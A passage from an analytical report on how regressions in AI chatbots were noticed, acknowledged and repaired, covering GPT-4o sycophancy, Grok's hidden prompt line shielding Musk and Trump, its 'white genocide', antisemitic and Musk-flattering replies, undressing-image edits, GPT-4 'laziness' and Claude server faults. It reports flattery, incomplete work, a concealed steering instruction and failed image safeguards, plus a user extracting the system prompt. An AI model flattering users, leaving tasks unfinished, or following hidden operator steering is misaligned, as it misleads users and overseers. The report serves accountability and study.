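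If OpenAI restored the March version, the rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left the milder form that people had complained about since late March. Altman's Sunday post had blamed "the last couple of" updates, which included the one OpenAI was about to restore. Two weeks after the rollback, Futurism saw "little evidence that anything was actually fixed". That judgement is hard to check without measurements of sycophancy from before and after the rollback, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it at the time.

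This milder fault has no clear repair date. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was testing further fixes, but the default model changed only with GPT-5 in August, more than four months after the March update. Some users then complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, and customers could choose a "friendly" personality. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the retirement in its release notes.

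## Public replies on X: the Grok episodes

ChatGPT's flattery became public because users copied private answers into posts. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers in public on Musk's social network X, where anyone can tag @grok under a post and ask, for example, whether a claim is true. The bot often replies with its own post, in under 450 characters, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

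Grok replies in the thread, where people who never asked it anything can read the answer. They seem to treat its posts much like any others. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of public threads with the bot, found almost no difference in likes between Grok's posts and users' posts, but Grok's received 37.5% fewer direct replies after adjustment for how active each conversation was.

These replies are also very numerous. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected 452,045 of them from 7 March 2025, its date for Grok's integration into X, to 28 May. That is more than 5,000 a day in a sample alone. At that rate, a fault in one reply in a hundred would appear in public about 50 times on its first day.

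The account's page also lists its replies, so anyone who sees a strange one can check within a minute whether the others are strange too. Readers can open a public reply themselves, whereas with a screenshot they have to trust whoever made it. Once someone deletes the post, they can no longer check it, which happened in several of the cases below.

### The line about Musk and Trump, February 2025

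The first Grok episode of 2025 came two weeks before the date *Asking Grok* gives for the integration. Users noticed the fault in their own chats and reported it on X, much as ChatGPT users did two months later.

On Sunday 23 February, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted a line from Grok 3's instructions that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (reproduced in Latin Times, 2025). According to eWeek, a user got the line by asking Grok to print the instructions it followed when looking for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The rule also appeared in Grok's "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) describes one successful attempt to reproduce this, but by the time the article appeared that Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump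 again.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, explained the change the same day. He wrote that an employee had made it without asking anyone and that xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He added that Musk was not involved and that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin presents the episode as a success for openness in Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), since users had been able to read the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) objects that the same prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that that instruction was only meant to keep the prompt from slipping into answers by accident.

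Users therefore got the line removed and explained in less than a day, but nobody outside xAI knows how long they took to find it, because xAI never published the date of the change. The delay was probably short. xAI had released Grok 3 earlier that week, and on 22 February The Decoder was still reporting answers in which the model called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation. If those answers were recent, the line was at most a day or two old.

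On 13 April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk or Trump when asked the same question. Grok instead called the matter inconclusive, even after rephrasing and follow-up questions. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company had adjusted the model in another way, such as further training, which would not show up in the prompt. This change also has no known start date, but it came to light seven weeks after the February line did. An evasive answer looks reasonable on its own, so only someone who remembered the earlier answer would notice the change.

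### South Africa in every thread, 14 May 2025

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the @grok account. (xAI gave the time as "PST", which taken literally would be 4:15 AM in California, then on summer time.) Grok then began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are being killed in an organised racial campaign. A user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay got an answer about farm attacks and a protest song. Others got similar replies when they asked about a picture of a dog and the renaming of a streaming service.

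Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). He wrote that he couldn't stop reading "the Grok reply page". The pattern was obvious from other people's conversations, so he did not have to ask the bot anything. When users complained to Grok itself, it apologised and then returned to the subject of South Africa.

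Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. The sources give no clock time for Toler's first post or for the last bad reply, so it is unclear how long the replies continued before and after they were noticed, but all of this happened on one day. xAI posted its explanation late on Thursday, roughly 40 hours after the change, having ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

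VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement in which xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. Whoever made the change had bypassed the usual code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

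Critics focused on the statement's failure to name the person responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* notes that xAI did not call the person an employee. It suggests that the person was Musk, who had shared a post about murdered white farmers the day before. Grok had corrected the post when users asked about it. At the time of the modification, Musk was flying to Qatar, where it was early afternoon. Gizmodo concedes that it has no proof and that staff might have acted to please him. One explanation from Grok was that "some rogue employee" was responsible, but this is weak evidence because chatbots can invent explanations. In Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*, a critic said that the people in charge of such systems can easily manipulate what users take to be the truth, whether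 or not anyone breaks internal rules.

It is also unclear whether the effects ended on Wednesday. On 15 May, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the established figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this reply might be a side effect of instructions Grok had reportedly received to distrust "mainstream narratives". By 21 May, Grok was answering such questions from mainstream academic sources. If the instructions caused the Holocaust reply, the exposure window was at least a day rather than several hours. The Holocaust reply was on topic, so recognising it as false took some knowledge of history, whereas anyone could have seen that the South African replies had nothing to do with the question.

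### Sixteen hours in July 2025

xAI said the next fault began at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update to an "upstream code path" (code that prepares the input before it reaches the model) accidentally brought back old instructions for how @grok should read posts on X. Under these instructions, Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and was supposed to reflect the tone of the post and reply like a human. xAI identified these lines through ablations, in which engineers remove parts of the instructions and see whether the behaviour changes.

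In a public thread, such instructions can reinforce a fault, because Grok takes its tone from the posts above it, some of which may be hateful, and its own reply becomes part of its next input. On 8 July, after a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg insulted children killed in a Texas flood, Grok wrote that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how far-right users then found the replies and began asking for more. One asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. The public replies had made the fault visible within hours, including to users who wanted to make it worse.

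xAI says it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. If that means between 6 AM and noon in California, the company needed 7 to 13 hours to notice and another 3 to 9 to act. It disabled the bot after 16 hours, which would be about 3 PM in California and 6 PM in New York. Other accounts fit this timing. NPR reports that Grok's public text answers stopped on Tuesday afternoon, and Czopek dates the account's promise to remove the posts to about 7 PM Eastern. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that private chats with Grok continued, which makes sense if the fault lay in how the bot read public threads.

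Musk gave a first explanation on Wednesday, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI published a technical explanation late on Friday 11 July, about four days after the change.

#### What the explanation leaves out

Critics objected that Grok had raised antisemitic themes without being asked. Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that no user had prompted, and NPR reports that Grok itself drew attention to the Steinberg surname. Musk's explanation does not account for such replies. xAI's later explanation accounts for some of them, because a bot that copies the tone of a thread can pick up hatred from someone other than the person asking. But it still depends on the claim that the problem began on Monday night, and there is evidence against that.

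On the morning of Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That Sunday, Ha (2025) reported on the results in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes the exchange behind Ha's headline, in which a user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films, and Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives. The question was leading, but according to eWeek, Grok had written in June that claims of "Jewish control" were antisemitic. MobileSyrup (2025) reproduces a post dated 7 July in which Grok defended its new answer as well documented.

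A few exchanges cannot prove that Grok's behaviour had changed, but they are consistent with a known change to its system prompt. Over the weekend xAI had added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them, and another telling it to assume media viewpoints were biased. xAI removed the first line on Tuesday, the day it disabled the bot, but did not include it among the lines it later blamed. Since both sets of instructions encouraged Grok to offend, and xAI dealt with both at about the same time, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. A milder fault may have preceded the widely reported one, as with GPT-4o that spring.

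The intervals depend heavily on the start date chosen. Times in the table are Pacific, and the last column assumes that the July regression began with the update Musk announced on 4 July.

| | February | May | July, by xAI's account | July, from 4 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change live | not public | 14 May, 3:15 AM | 7 July, 11 PM | 4 July |
| First public report | 23 February | 14 May | 8 July | 6 July |
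| Stopped | 23 February | 14 May | 8 July, 3 PM | 8 July, 3 PM |
| Explained | 23 February | 15 May, night | 11 July, night | 11 July, night |
| Change to first report | unknown | under a day | under 16 hours | 2 days |
| Change to stop | unknown | under a day | 16 hours | 4 days |
| Change to explanation | unknown | about 40 hours | 4 days | 7 days |

If the later start date is right, users took some hours overnight and in the morning to notice the change, and xAI took about as long to act. If the earlier one is right, users took about two days to report the change and xAI took another two to stop it. xAI disabled the bot only once Grok was praising Hitler, not in response to the reports of 6 July.

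### The promises of May, tested in July

xAI had promised to publish its prompts, and this worked to a degree. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, could point to the new instructions in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). The article appeared at 7:53 AM Pacific time on 8 July, about seven hours before xAI disabled the bot. Hansen dated the change to Monday, NPR to Sunday. Either way, outsiders had a plausible cause for Grok's shift to the right while the episode was still unfolding, which nobody had had for ChatGPT in April.

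But the published prompt did not contain everything that mattered. The lines xAI later blamed had entered through other code, and were not the ones Hansen and the press had quoted before the shutdown. The Decoder had warned in May that a developer could steer a model by means other than its prompt, and Babuschkin had answered, "Good point". Even with a complete and current file, someone would still have had to read it, guess what a new sentence would do and persuade xAI to act.

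It is harder to judge whether xAI kept its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. The company described the July change as a code update and did not say whether anyone had reviewed it. It may have kept the promise as worded, since a reviewer could have approved the update without realising that it would bring back old instructions, and the "politically incorrect" line was not a secret edit.

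The monitoring team, which xAI had said would respond to incidents that automated systems missed, should have made the clearest difference. The update went live late in the evening, when a round-the-clock team is most useful. By xAI's own account, it noticed the problem only the next morning, and the bot kept posting until the afternoon. The sources do not establish whether the team existed by then. If it did, it either missed the replies overnight or lacked the authority to switch the bot off. In May, xAI had also stopped a night-time change within the day, without such a team.

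### Praise for Musk, November 2025

xAI announced Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, and its website lists the release under the 18th. On the 18th, an X user asked @grok to describe Musk's physique, mind and relationship with his children. The answer had him "lean and wiry" with a mind at "genius level". Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* (2025) traces how the exchange spread. By the next day, posts about it were drawing more than 20,000 likes, and users were competing to get the most absurd comparison. Grok ranked Musk above the basketball player LeBron James in "holistic fitness" and thought he would beat Mike Tyson in a fight.

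On 20 November, Musk attributed Grok's replies "earlier today" to "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make a model misbehave. Many users were baiting the bot by then, so this describes some of what happened, but not the first exchange, which took place two days earlier and consisted of plain questions. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* makes the same objection and notes that xAI answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". xAI deleted many of the posts and seems to have toned down the praise, but it gave no technical explanation.

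The new model is a likely but unproven cause. Know Your Meme cites a report by the news site Gadgets360 that Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor on measures of sycophancy and deception. But The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025), a Reuters report of 21 November, reports that users noticed such answers "over the past week", which could include days before the release. If Grok 4.1 was the cause, users noticed within about a day. The praise continued for about two days after that, so the fix took longer, and xAI never gave a date for it.

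### Image edits, December 2025 to January 2026

In late December 2025, X added an "edit image" button that let users change pictures with Grok. Some used it to undress photographs of women and children without their consent. This failure of safeguards counts as a regression, even though the update handled harmless requests as its designers intended. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that complaints poured into X after the rollout. By 3 January the Grok account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them."

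It is hard to tell whether a post from @grok is an acknowledgement by xAI, because both the bot and the company post from the account. If a person at xAI wrote this post, the company had admitted the problem by 3 January. If the model generated it in reply to a user, the company's first clear response came on 9 January, when xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the separate Grok app still made pictures for everyone. Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026) quoted critics who called the measure "insulting" and "not effective", since anyone willing to pay could still use the feature.

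On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing images of real people at all (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X kept the restriction to subscribers as what it called an "extra layer of protection" (Channels TV, 2026, *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash*). Musk invited users to test the new safeguards in public, asking, "Can anyone actually break Grok image moderation?" On the afternoon of 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change pictures through the edit button. X said it was blocking such edits in Britain to comply with the law, but TechSpot (2026) reports that in tests there by The Verge, the X apps and websites still produced them.

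Here repair clearly took longer than noticing. The exact rollout date is missing, but many people complained within days, and the fix was still incomplete at least 12 days after the account's post about safeguards. Engineers can undo a prompt edit by restoring the old text, but to stop the images they had to close several routes (replies on X, the edit button, the separate app) without withdrawing a feature the company wanted to keep. The delay mattered more than in the earlier episodes because each new image harmed the person in it. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X over one 24-hour period. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the United Kingdom, the European Union and California opened investigations.

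### Gibberish in private chats, August 2026

On 19 August 2026, some users of Grok Lite on Grok.com began to receive meaningless strings of words. One user who asked for a PDF received several paragraphs of nonsense. In *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) says that users posted many complaints on Grok's Reddit forum, while @grok on X kept working normally. TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault, which probably affected only a small group. Starting a new session often fixed it, though some users reported that it returned.

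Nobody has linked the gibberish to an update, so it may not be a regression. Although the gibberish was obvious, outsiders could not check it by opening the account's replies and had to rely on what affected users posted. On Thursday morning the Grok account answered complaints on X by calling the output a rare, temporary "word salad" and pointing to xAI's status page, which listed every service as fully operational. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) was still covering the complaints on Monday 24 August.

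## Forums and home-made tests: GPT-4 "laziness" in 2023 and 2024

In late 2023, people who used GPT-4 for programming and other long tasks began to complain that it left work unfinished, which they called laziness. It would write part of a program and put a comment such as "the rest of your logic here" in place of the remaining code, or explain how to do a task instead of doing it. An unfinished answer is weaker evidence of a regression than an absurd compliment or a post praising Hitler, because nobody can tell from it whether the previous month's version would have done better. To show that GPT-4 had got worse, users needed its earlier answers to the same prompts, and few had kept them. Instead, they compared notes on Reddit, X and OpenAI's developer forum, and some ran their own tests.

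### The quarrel of summer 2023

A similar dispute had begun a few months earlier. On 13 June 2023 OpenAI gave API users a successor to the March version of GPT-4. The next day a developer wrote on OpenAI's forum that function calling, a new feature that lets the model pass instructions to other software, regularly got the parameters wrong. Virtualization Review (2023) reproduces the post. The developer had just moved a working chatbot to the new feature, so they knew what had changed and when, but they still planned to check their own prompts for mistakes.

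ChatGPT users had less information. Futurism quoted one who wrote on 14 June that GPT-4 had been getting worse for "the last few days to maybe a week", in which case the decline would have begun before the new version's release. Daily Dot found a Reddit thread from the same month titled "Is GPT-4 becoming lazy? Or is it me?", in which someone replied, "Oh hey it's this post again". Such complaints were already so common that people could easily have dismissed a real decline.

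After Business Insider reported on the complaints, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, wrote on 13 July, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber". He hypothesized that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed. He also asked for examples and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI* (2023), attributed one of those he received to a bug.

That same month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to prove him wrong. The researchers put the same questions to the March and June versions through the API. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. They also set 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site that judges solutions automatically. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

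Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that these results showed changed behaviour, not lost ability. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects which abilities the model displays for a given prompt. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime, and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither version was working out the answer, and the March version scored higher on the original test because every number in it was prime.

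The programming result had a similar weakness. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made LeetCode reject it. Chen and colleagues later stripped out the extra text and found that 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones.

Users could still have had a real problem. Software that ran GPT-4's code exactly as it arrived would have broken in June, however good the code was. In another test, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it consistently capitalised the first letter. By October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) were saying that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability, but the update was still a regression for anyone whose product had stopped working.

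On 20 July, OpenAI admitted in an update to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that new models can do worse on some tasks. The update also postponed the retirement of the March version from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest. API users could therefore keep comparing both versions' answers to the same prompt, which ChatGPT users could not do. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought the lack of release notes might be the most important issue.

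### From GPT-4 Turbo to "much less lazy"

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, named `gpt-4-1106-preview` in the API. It could take in more than 300 pages of text at once, and it cost API users a third as much as GPT-4 for input and half as much for output.

Two complaints are dated 28 November 2023. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, repeated a series of data analyses he had done with GPT-4 before. In his post, reproduced by Digital Trends (2023), he wrote that the model still knew what to do "but keeps telling me to do the work", and that one step had become many. An X user named Rohit complained that ChatGPT had answered a request for a table with only the first three lines, according to MySmartPrice (2023). They were probably not the first to notice, since Mollick began by mentioning that people were already discussing it.

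OpenAI (2023) replied on X on the evening of 7 December, Californian time, that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", had not updated the model since 11 November, and was looking into a fix. On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced `gpt-4-0125-preview`, a version "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". On 4 February, Altman joked that GPT-4 had made "a slow start on its new year's resolutions" but should now be "much less lazy", as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* (2024) reports.

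The intervals depend on whether the regression began with the launch of GPT-4 Turbo or with the last update OpenAI mentioned.

| | From the launch | From the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Change live | 6 November | 11 November |
| First dated complaint | 28 November | 28 November |
| Acknowledgement | 7 December | 7 December |
| First fix | 25 January | 25 January |
| Noticing delay | 22 days | 17 days |
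| Acknowledgement delay | 9 days | 9 days |
| Repair delay | 49 days | 49 days |
| Exposure window, to the first fix | 80 days | 75 days |

OpenAI therefore took about four weeks from the last update to acknowledge the complaints. Even then it did not quite say the model had got worse. OpenAI did not blame an update in its December posts, although Tom's Guide later wrote that the company had revealed that month that the model became lazy after one.

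The end date is also doubtful. The January version was a preview for API users, and Nield warned in *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?* that people on other versions might still notice problems. If ChatGPT users got the improvement only around the time of Altman's post, their exposure window, counted from 11 November, was 85 days.

### What the forum threads could show

On OpenAI's forum, people doing very different work reported similar trouble. In *GPT4-Turbo more "stupid/lazy"*, someone who had made 15 to 20 WordPress plugins with the old GPT-4 found that Turbo forgot instructions and earlier choices when it edited its own code. Another member had to "practically beg" ChatGPT for complete programs. In *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy*, the developer of an application for legal texts got answers that stopped mid-sentence, and another user estimated that jobs that once took one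 or two exchanges now took 10 to 20. Eric Hartford wrote on X that he had asked ChatGPT for a Kotlin program and received a list of steps. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot*, he said it would have written the code a few weeks earlier.

Parallel reports like these are better evidence than any single report, but weaker than their number suggests, because anyone who has just read a thread about laziness will look for it in the next answer. The threads also had far more readers than writers. *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* had 30 replies and 19,804 views, according to the count shown below a post by AndersenWebworks (2024) in *GPT 3.5 Turbo is Lazy when Generating Code*. Nobody knows how many of those readers had seen the fault themselves and how many had found nothing wrong.

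The first person to reply in the "stupid/lazy" thread asked for specific prompts that had worked with the earlier model and now failed, ideally with both models' answers. The original poster added several examples but mostly described what had happened instead of showing both answers. Another participant admitted that his experience was anecdotal because his prompts had changed over the previous six to nine months.

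Some researchers were already collecting the kind of baseline the forums lacked. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a dataset of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, recorded daily or monthly. Public services that track models for ordinary users came later.

Forum members also disagreed about when the trouble began. One dated it to May 2023 or even March, long before GPT-4 Turbo existed. Another compared current answers with those from three months earlier, and suspected a different OpenAI model that his application used to search texts. These threads may have mixed reports of several regressions with complaints unrelated to any update.

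One member of the "stupid/lazy" thread drew a useful distinction between skipping the work and losing track of a long list of instructions, which he argued were separate faults, perhaps with separate causes. He had reduced the second by naming every step in his prompts and building reminders into the output. His explanation, that OpenAI had given Turbo a way of relating distant parts of a text that took less computation, was a guess that no outsider could test. But if he was right that there were two faults, a fix for unfinished tasks would not help some of the people who had complained.

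### How "no change" and "worse" could both be true

OpenAI's statement that it had not updated the model since 11 November baffled some readers. One asked how a model could start to behave differently if nobody had changed anything.

The change had most likely come earlier, when users moved from the old GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. If Turbo left more work unfinished from its first day, people who switched to it in November would have got worse answers than in October, even if the model had not changed since 11 November. More than 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to Turbo by late January, according to OpenAI.

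API customers chose the model by name, but people using ChatGPT had to work out which one they had. One forum member asked ChatGPT when its training data ended, got the answer "early 2023", and concluded from OpenAI's documentation that the model had to be Turbo. The test was sensible, but chatbots are unreliable sources about themselves. In the same conversation, ChatGPT called itself "a simulated version of OpenAI's language models", and the member wondered whether that explained the decline.

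In a second post, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2023), OpenAI explained that it had not meant that the model had changed by itself. It said that the differences could be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice the pattern. Someone who asks for recipes and short emails may never encounter a fault that affects only long programs, though a programmer may encounter it every day. An employee who tries the new version on a few short questions may also miss it, and an average score across all kinds of prompts will barely change.

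In further posts, OpenAI described training chat models as an "artisanal, multi-person effort". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, the company said that separate training runs can produce models that differ in personality and tendency to refuse, even when the runs use the same data. This makes it plausible that nobody at OpenAI intended the laziness. Some outsiders suspected instead that OpenAI had made Turbo less capable to save money, but they had no direct evidence.

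Mollick thought the cause might instead be an overloaded system or an unannounced change to the prompt. OpenAI's statement about the model did not rule out either possibility.

### The winter-break hypothesis

Some users suggested that ChatGPT's behaviour could have changed without an update because its system prompt contained the current date. People tend to slow down in December, and a model trained on their writing might have learned to do the same. One user replying to OpenAI's post on X wondered whether language models "get seasonal depression".

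Rob Lynch, who according to CIO Dive was head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, used the API to test whether the date affected the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He repeatedly asked the model to write a machine learning program without using existing libraries. He collected 477 answers with a May date in the system prompt and 477 with a December date. The average length was 4,298 (presumably characters) for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. Lynch reported a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ in a post that Willison reproduces. If the date made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than once in four million such experiments.

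Others could not reproduce the result. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that one of them, Ian Arawjo, used a statistical test better suited to the data and found no difference in length. On 12 December, Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis unproven, and it remains so.

Even if Lynch's effect was real, it was too small to explain the complaints. In an 80-line program, 5% is four lines, but users reported that whole functions were missing, and a shorter program can still be complete. Lynch used a single prompt, so the result might not hold for other tasks. He also took both sets of answers from the same model, so he could not tell whether Turbo was worse than the version of GPT-4 that people had used in the summer. Altman's remark about a slow start to the new year also counts against a simple December effect, since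 the trouble did not go away in January.

I still think Lynch's test was better than most of what people posted on the forums. He changed only one thing and published his numbers, so other people could check the claim within days.

### A benchmark for laziness

Paul Gauthier, who develops the open-source programming assistant aider, built a more useful test in December 2023. Aider sends a user's code to a language model and applies the edits that come back. Gauthier had long tested models on 133 short Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo was usually lazy on only two or three of them, about 2%, which a tester could easily put down to bad luck. The affected exercises had the most code and required the model to reorganise an existing program.

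So he wrote a test made up entirely of such tasks, which he describes in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*. A script searched nine popular open-source projects and found 89 large files containing a function that the model could move without rewriting it. For each file, the model had to move the function and update the code that used it. The benchmark then checked automatically that the file was still valid Python, that the function was in its new place and about as long as before, and that the part it came from had shrunk by about the same amount. A model that replaced the body of the function with a comment would fail the length check. Gauthier claimed only that the test caught missing code, not that it proved an edit correct.

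He ran the test with two formats for edits. In aider's existing format, the model quoted a block of old code and then gave its replacement. In the new format, it wrote a "unified diff", a standard notation that marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus.

| Share of tasks passed | June GPT-4 | November GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Existing format | 26% | 20% |
| Unified diff | 59% | 61% |

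This test finally compared the old and new models on the same tasks, but the result was unclear. The two scored about the same with unified diffs, but 28% of the files were too long for the older June model to process, so it could not have scored above 72%. It passed about four in five of the files it could process. This suggests that the older model was better at the tasks it could attempt, unless the shorter files were also easier.

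The score also measures more than laziness. In the existing format, Turbo failed about 71 of the 89 tasks but left lazy comments in only 12, so most failures must have had other causes. The number of tasks with lazy comments, a more direct measure, fell from 12 to four with unified diffs. Gauthier suspected that the model was more rigorous when it seemed to be writing for a program rather than talking to a person. He had reduced the laziness by changing the harness, weeks before OpenAI released a new model.

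The benchmark also tested advice from the forums, where users had been trading prompts meant to shame or bribe GPT-4 into finishing. One forum member reported in *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* that ChatGPT gave full output after being told that the user's hands were deteriorating and that typing would hurt. Gauthier tried a similar prompt, in which the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. It lowered the scores in both formats. The forum member may well have got the missing code, but one success could not show that the prompt had caused it.

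When OpenAI released its January version, Gauthier ran the same 89 tasks on it. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model beat the November one in the older format but did worse with unified diffs, and that it seemed lazier overall. On 9 April 2024, Aider (2024) reported that the next version, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, was much more prone to lazy coding than either preview. These tests all covered one kind of Python task through the API, and OpenAI may have improved ChatGPT's answers to other requests. For programmers who used aider, though, the 25 January release was only an attempted fix, so the 75-day exposure window is a minimum.

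## Bug reports and session logs: the Claude regressions of 2025 and 2026

The users who called GPT-4 lazy rarely had its old answers to show. Programmers who use a coding assistant such as Claude Code have better records, because the assistant saves a log of each session on their machine, including the files it read and the changes it made. They can search these logs for the week in which something changed, or send the log of a bad session to the assistant's developer. Anthropic has twice had to explain a run of regressions in Claude, in September 2025 and in April 2026. Both times it thanked users for reports that had helped its engineers find the faults.

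### From complaint to transcript

Claude Code users can report a bad result by typing `/bug` or `/feedback`, and users of the Claude apps can press thumbs-down. These reports matter because Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that nobody has submitted as feedback. Engineers who read a Reddit post complaining that Claude has become stupid learn that someone is unhappy, but they have nothing to examine. Anthropic lists its privacy controls among the reasons it was slow to diagnose the faults of 2025.

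Other users can't see a private report, so they can't confirm it. Public reports go to GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can open an "issue" about Claude Code. Others can add their own logs or report having the same problem, and Anthropic's staff can reply to the issue and close it. Anthropic publishes information for users on its status page.

### Three server faults, August and September 2025

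In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent. Its engineers found three faults, all in the serving infrastructure.

The routing fault began on 5 August. Some requests of ordinary length to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Those requests got worse answers, and Anthropic has not explained why. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

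Because the routing was sticky, the damage was concentrated on some users. Suppose the router had sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong server at random. A programmer who made 50 requests in an afternoon would have had a one-in-three chance of getting at least one bad answer, and might well have ignored it. If each programmer had instead stayed on one server all afternoon, 0.8% of them would have got 50 bad answers in a row and the rest none. The actual pattern was between these two cases. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted, and some of them had follow-up messages sent to the same wrong server.

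On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring its servers that run on TPUs, chips designed by Google. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that did not fit the context, so an English answer could contain a Thai greeting, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

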